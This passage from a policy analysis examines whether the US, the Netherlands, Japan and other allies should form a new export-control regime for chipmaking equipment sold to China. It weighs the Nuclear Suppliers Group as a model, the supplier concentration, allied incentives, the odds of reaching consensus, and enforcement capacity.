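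| Licensing policy | Generally a presumption of denial for controlled chips bound for China | Case by case, for all destinations | No presumption of denial, according to Reuters in 2023 |

When the trilateral understanding was new, Kevin Wolf told the US Senate that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not. For instance, an American engineer needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, but a Dutch or Japanese engineer does not need one under their own country's export control law unless the work falls under a separate weapons or military control.

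A list without extraterritorial reach also allows companies to move production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis later found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. That was legal, but it defeated much of the control's purpose.

The country-neutral approach is harder to judge. In Washington's view, it allows a government to adopt the right list and then approve sales to China. Researchers at SIPRI regard neutrality as a strength of the multilateral regimes and warn that widespread controls on particular states could undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general. The Dutch approach preserves neutrality but leaves China policy to individual licensing decisions that outsiders rarely see.

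### Whether the patchwork amounts to a regime

The CSIS study of Wassenaar minus one is too generous when it describes the American system of licence exceptions as functioning like "a de facto multilateral regime". The four existing regimes are informal bodies with no treaty behind them, so the standard is low. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, they all have export guidelines, control lists and a system for exchanging information. The American system has much of a common list but little in the way of common guidelines or information exchange.

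The control list is the strongest part of the allies' arrangement. Since November 2025 all 27 EU states have had the same additional entries, and Britain has aligned many of its own with them. The United States also recognises equivalent controls in Japan and Australia through its licence exception. But the participants have no single agreed text and no regular procedure for amending one together. The EU, Britain and the United States each publish their own version on their own schedule.

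The allies have few common licensing guidelines, so two governments can reach opposite decisions on sales to the same Chinese customer. EU states notify one another of their national lists, but no comparable public system covers the wider group. Wassenaar requires members to report approving a sale similar to one another member has refused, but only for certain items on its own list, and immersion lithography machines are not among them. If the Netherlands refused to sell one to a Chinese chipmaker and Japan then approved a similar sale, Wassenaar's rules would not require Japan to tell the Dutch.

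The January 2023 understanding goes further on this point than Wassenaar, because its promise not to backfill is a rule against undercutting. But the promise is unpublished and involves only three governments. It does not include South Korea and Germany, which Allen and Benson wanted to bring in because of their roles in making chips and equipment components.

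## The case for a new regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group model

The gaps in the allies' patchwork of controls have led several American analysts to call for a permanent body. They disagree about who should belong to it and how much it should cover.

### Who proposed what

The most detailed plan appeared in WorldECR in May 2022, five months before the American chip rules. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, called for a fifth regime of "techno-democracies" alongside the existing four. It would adopt controls that Russia was obstructing elsewhere and address problems outside the older regimes' mandates, such as China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, its military use of civilian technology, and the use of commercial products to violate human rights. Wolf and Weinstein ruled out protectionism as a purpose, though they admitted the line would be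 hard to draw.

The proposed regime would start small. Willing allies would write down the controls they had just imposed on Russia, agree on a charter, and then quickly adopt a first joint measure, probably a control on unlisted goods for military users in countries under an arms embargo. Each member would need the legal power to control exports to named countries, including China, and would have to spend more on its export control agency. In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to their exports.

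Sujai Shivakumar and two colleagues, writing for CSIS after the October 2022 rules, wanted a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. Its members would notify one another before exporting. In a 2023 commentary for CSIS, William Reinsch instead preferred a series of "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that produce it. He thought the United States had essentially created one for chipmaking tools. He still saw advantages in a reformed Wassenaar, which already has a secretariat and a control list.

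Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, made a similar case for "sub-regimes" of like-minded states in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022). He gave chip controls against China as an example and named the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain as possible members.

Gregory Allen has been more cautious about new institutions. In a 2023 CSIS paper, Allen and Benson said that carrying out the trilateral deal would "advance the formation of a new plurilateral export controls regime on semiconductors", which ideally the whole EU would join. Allen and Goldston's 2025 paper, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, made five recommendations, none of which was to found a new body. They wanted allies to restrict the help their citizens give to advanced chip factories in China, adopt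 controls specific to China, create their own versions of the FDPR, impose heavier penalties and spend more on enforcement. They thought allies could do most of this under existing law, with new legislation for the FDPR equivalents if necessary.

Allen does not propose the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a model in the 2023 paper, the 2025 recommendations or his December 2025 Senate testimony. Ford discusses the NSG at length but looks to COCOM for lessons about China. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) offers the closest nuclear analogy, a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, states promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, whereas the NSG is an informal group of exporters that agree on conditions for their sales. The NSG is closer to what Reinsch and Ford have in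 mind, though neither drafted a chip regime modelled on it.

### How the NSG works

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a country could divert technology supplied for peaceful purposes to weapons work. The following year, seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. They published guidelines in 1978 but then stopped meeting for more than a decade, partly because of French reluctance and changing American priorities. They did not add controls on dual-use goods until 1992. Ford dates the group to 1975, while Rogowsky (2026), a study of export control coordination among the G7 countries, gives 1992, and both dates are defensible.

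The guidelines have two parts, each with its own list of items. One covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, which members should generally sell only if the buying country accepts international inspections. The other covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools. Members apply both through their own laws, as Wassenaar members do. In the United States, three agencies share this work, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

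The NSG also has a practice against undercutting. A member that refuses to sell a listed dual-use item tells the others, and they are expected to consult that member before approving an essentially identical sale. Wassenaar members need only report such a sale afterwards, if at all. If a chip regime adopted the NSG practice, Japan would have to consult the Netherlands before selling a Chinese chipmaker a machine that the Dutch had refused to supply. Japan could still go ahead with the sale, so the practice is much weaker than COCOM's veto.

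Like the NSG, a chip regime could start with a few suppliers, set common conditions of sale, require consultation after a refusal and admit more members later. The NSG has grown from seven members to almost fifty.

Copying the NSG's consensus rule would again let a single member block controls, which is the problem the allies want to escape. Russia and China are both NSG members, so using the group for chip controls would give China a veto over restrictions aimed at it. Ford describes the group as "quite stalemated" over whether to admit India. Its members have also failed to agree that buyers must accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter form of international inspection. The United States and Japan insist on it, but China, Russia and South Korea do not, and Ford argues that this laxity has become a selling point for their nuclear industries. The group's consultation practice does little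 about this undercutting, because the lenient suppliers are following the current guidelines.

The NSG also has a stronger foundation than a chip regime would have. Ford explains that even bitter rivals can cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, because each new nuclear power would reduce their advantage and increase the risk of war. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together during the Cold War. Nearly all the countries that buy nuclear technology have promised in that treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so conditions on sales help enforce a commitment the buyers have already made, whereas China has made no promise to do without advanced chips.

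Belfield's proposed agreement is meant to provide the missing treaty. It would build on existing chip export controls and support an international AI agency, which would harmonise and monitor national rules for the most advanced AI systems. This is a far larger project than a suppliers' club and would need support from countries that do not make chips.

### Whether a few countries control the supply

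A small regime makes sense only if its members control goods that China cannot get elsewhere. This is largely true of complete machines. Dutch and Japanese companies dominate lithography, and the American rules of October 2022 identified 11 other types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute, according to Allen and Benson's paper for CSIS.

Parts are harder to control. In an interview with The Wire China in late 2023, Allen said American officials had expected a lack of spare parts to force SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, to close or sharply reduce its advanced production. Instead, SMIC kept its factory running and made technical progress. Allen identified South Korea as an important source of parts and called for better tracking of what distributors sell. He also said Chinese toolmakers look up the foreign suppliers of American equipment companies and try to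 buy components from them directly.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan might therefore be enough for a regime covering complete machines, but one covering components would also need South Korea and Germany, and probably others. Reinsch warned in his CSIS commentary that the list of producers "may not be so short" if Washington extended its controls to other technologies. That is a good reason to prefer separate regimes, as he does, since a group chosen for lithography would have the wrong members for quantum computing or biotechnology.

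The suppliers' advantage will also shrink. Allen told The Wire China that Chinese machines for all the deposition and etching steps in making memory chips were "years away, but not decades away", although he thought extreme ultraviolet lithography might take China a decade or more. If a new regime took as long to set up as the NSG took to become fully functional, some of the goods it was meant to control might lose their importance before it was ready.

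### Whether the suppliers share a purpose

The argument is weakest on why allies would accept controls that name China. Allen and Goldston give two good reasons why allies avoid them. Allied companies would lose sales to ordinary commercial customers, and China might retaliate. ASML's equipment sales to China grew faster than its sales to the rest of the world between 2016 and 2024. Former American officials reported that allied governments did "not really understand" why Washington was imposing the controls. Allen and Goldston respond that country-neutral controls will fail as the older American ones did. Before 2022 the United States blocked chip sales to Chinese military customers but allowed sales to commercial ones, and shell companies passed the chips on to the military.

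The costs would fall unevenly. Rogowsky points out that Chinese retaliation could hit German machine tools, French aerospace parts or Italian luxury goods, while the American economy depends less on exports. Allies may also profit from one another's losses. In 2023, when China banned critical infrastructure operators from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron, South Korea did not stop Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. Each government therefore has to consider that China might single it out and that its allies might not compensate it.

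Rogowsky's point about compensation points to a weakness in the existing proposals. The benefits Wolf and Weinstein proposed in WorldECR would go to all members, but the losses would fall mostly on a few companies and countries. Direct compensation would address this better, but governments would have to estimate sales that never took place and persuade taxpayers to support some very profitable companies. Help for a country facing retaliation, such as better access to other members' markets, might be easier to defend.

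The losses may also be smaller than companies fear. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that controls had changed which equipment China bought without destroying demand. China bought more of the older machines, and chipmakers elsewhere bought the advanced ones that it could not. ASML's chief financial officer told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for silicon wafers, regardless of which country makes them. This is more reassuring for toolmakers than for companies with factories in China. Rogowsky notes that Samsung and SK Hynix suffered when the United States revoked the waivers that had let them supply their Chinese plants.

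American policy has made the common purpose harder to see. In August 2025, BIS approved the sale of two AI chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. A Dutch or Korean minister asked to give up Chinese sales for security reasons could reasonably object to those terms.

Supporters of a new regime often point to the 39 countries, including South Korea and Taiwan, that have aligned their controls on Russia. That coalition shows officials can coordinate quickly when governments want them to. But it formed in response to an invasion, and Wolf and Weinstein themselves acknowledged in WorldECR that few issues are as clear.

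### Whether a smaller group would agree faster

A small group is more likely to reach consensus than a large one. If each member has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposal and decides independently of the others, the chance that all *n* members accept it is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 43 per cent for Wassenaar's 42 members and about 89 per cent for a group of six, the size of Ford's example. For Wassenaar to match the smaller group's chance of agreement, each of its members would have to be 99.7 per cent likely to accept.

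The calculation exaggerates the difference, because governments do not decide independently. If the 26 EU states in Wassenaar always took the same position, the Arrangement would have only 17 independent decision-makers, and the chance of agreement would rise to 71 per cent.

The chance of agreement also depends on the proposal. A small regime would exist to handle the most contentious controls, so its members might be less likely to accept each one. If each member's probability of accepting fell to 87 per cent, the group of six would agree only 43 per cent of the time, no better than Wassenaar with a probability of 98 per cent per member. In either group, one member determined to object would prevent agreement.

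A better argument for a small group is that the consensus rule would do less harm there, because the vetoes would mostly belong to countries whose cooperation the others needed anyway. Russia can block a Wassenaar entry on lithography machines although it is not a major supplier of them. In a group of producers, the Netherlands could block the same entry, but a control on lithography would achieve little without Dutch participation.

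This advantage would diminish if the regime expanded as the NSG did, and it would face pressure to do so. Rogowsky reports that Germany wants countries such as India to take part so that the controls do not look like a Western bloc's rules. India resists anything resembling a Western club. The founders could limit the loss by letting only the members that produce a technology decide its controls, which other members would then apply, or by writing into the charter an expulsion procedure, which Wassenaar lacks.

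### Whether a standing body would be better than separate deals

In June 2023, Wolf and Weinstein argued in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* that the cooperation against Russia could fade unless governments built it into their laws, budgets and schedules. Rogowsky makes the most recent version of this argument and takes up the idea of a "Tech Control Alliance" to complement Wassenaar, with common lists, shared licensing data and updates in close to real time. He leaves open whether it is feasible, because governments would have to trust one another and give up some sovereignty.

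Wolf and Weinstein reported that most responses to their 2022 proposal were polite explanations of why a new regime was too difficult or unnecessary. The objections were that officials were already overstretched, that nobody had a clear idea of which technologies and countries to include, and that states with close economic ties to China feared retaliation. Wolf and Weinstein replied to the first objection that agencies should ask their legislatures for more staff, and to the second that the allies should agree on a vision and announce it together. The second reply largely restates the problem, since the objection was that the allies had not agreed on a vision. Wolf and Weinstein now expected that a regime might take many years, and they wanted allies to begin with common standards for the legal powers and resources of their export control agencies.

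National laws are a smaller obstacle than they seemed in 2022, when Wolf and Weinstein wrote that most allies could control little beyond the regimes' lists. Officials from allied governments told Allen and Goldston that after the invasion of Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would require new laws. But the EU list still largely depends on member states' commitments in the existing regimes. If only the Netherlands and Germany joined a new chip regime, their commitments would probably not be enough to change the EU list, and they might have to rely on national lists again.

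The United States can also use bilateral agreements instead of a regime. In October 2025 it signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia in which both countries promised to align with American export controls and prevent their companies from backfilling. Such agreements can include countries that a regime of producers would leave out, and Washington does not have to negotiate each new control with a group. But the partners have little say over the controls they must apply. A standing body would give allies more say, which might make them more willing to enforce the rules, but the United States would lose some of the freedom it has used to rewrite its chip controls almost every year.

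Enforcement would remain a national responsibility with or without a new regime. Allen and Goldston argue that effective controls require legal authority, the capacity to enforce them and the political will to do so. A regime could set standards for authority and capacity, but governments would need considerable political will before they founded one. Capacity is uneven even among the richest allies. BIS's 2024 budget was $222.4 million, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office in 2025, but BIS was still using licensing and enforcement systems from 2006 and 2008. In November 2024 it fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping silicon wafers to a company on the Entity List, about 3 per cent of the shipments' value.
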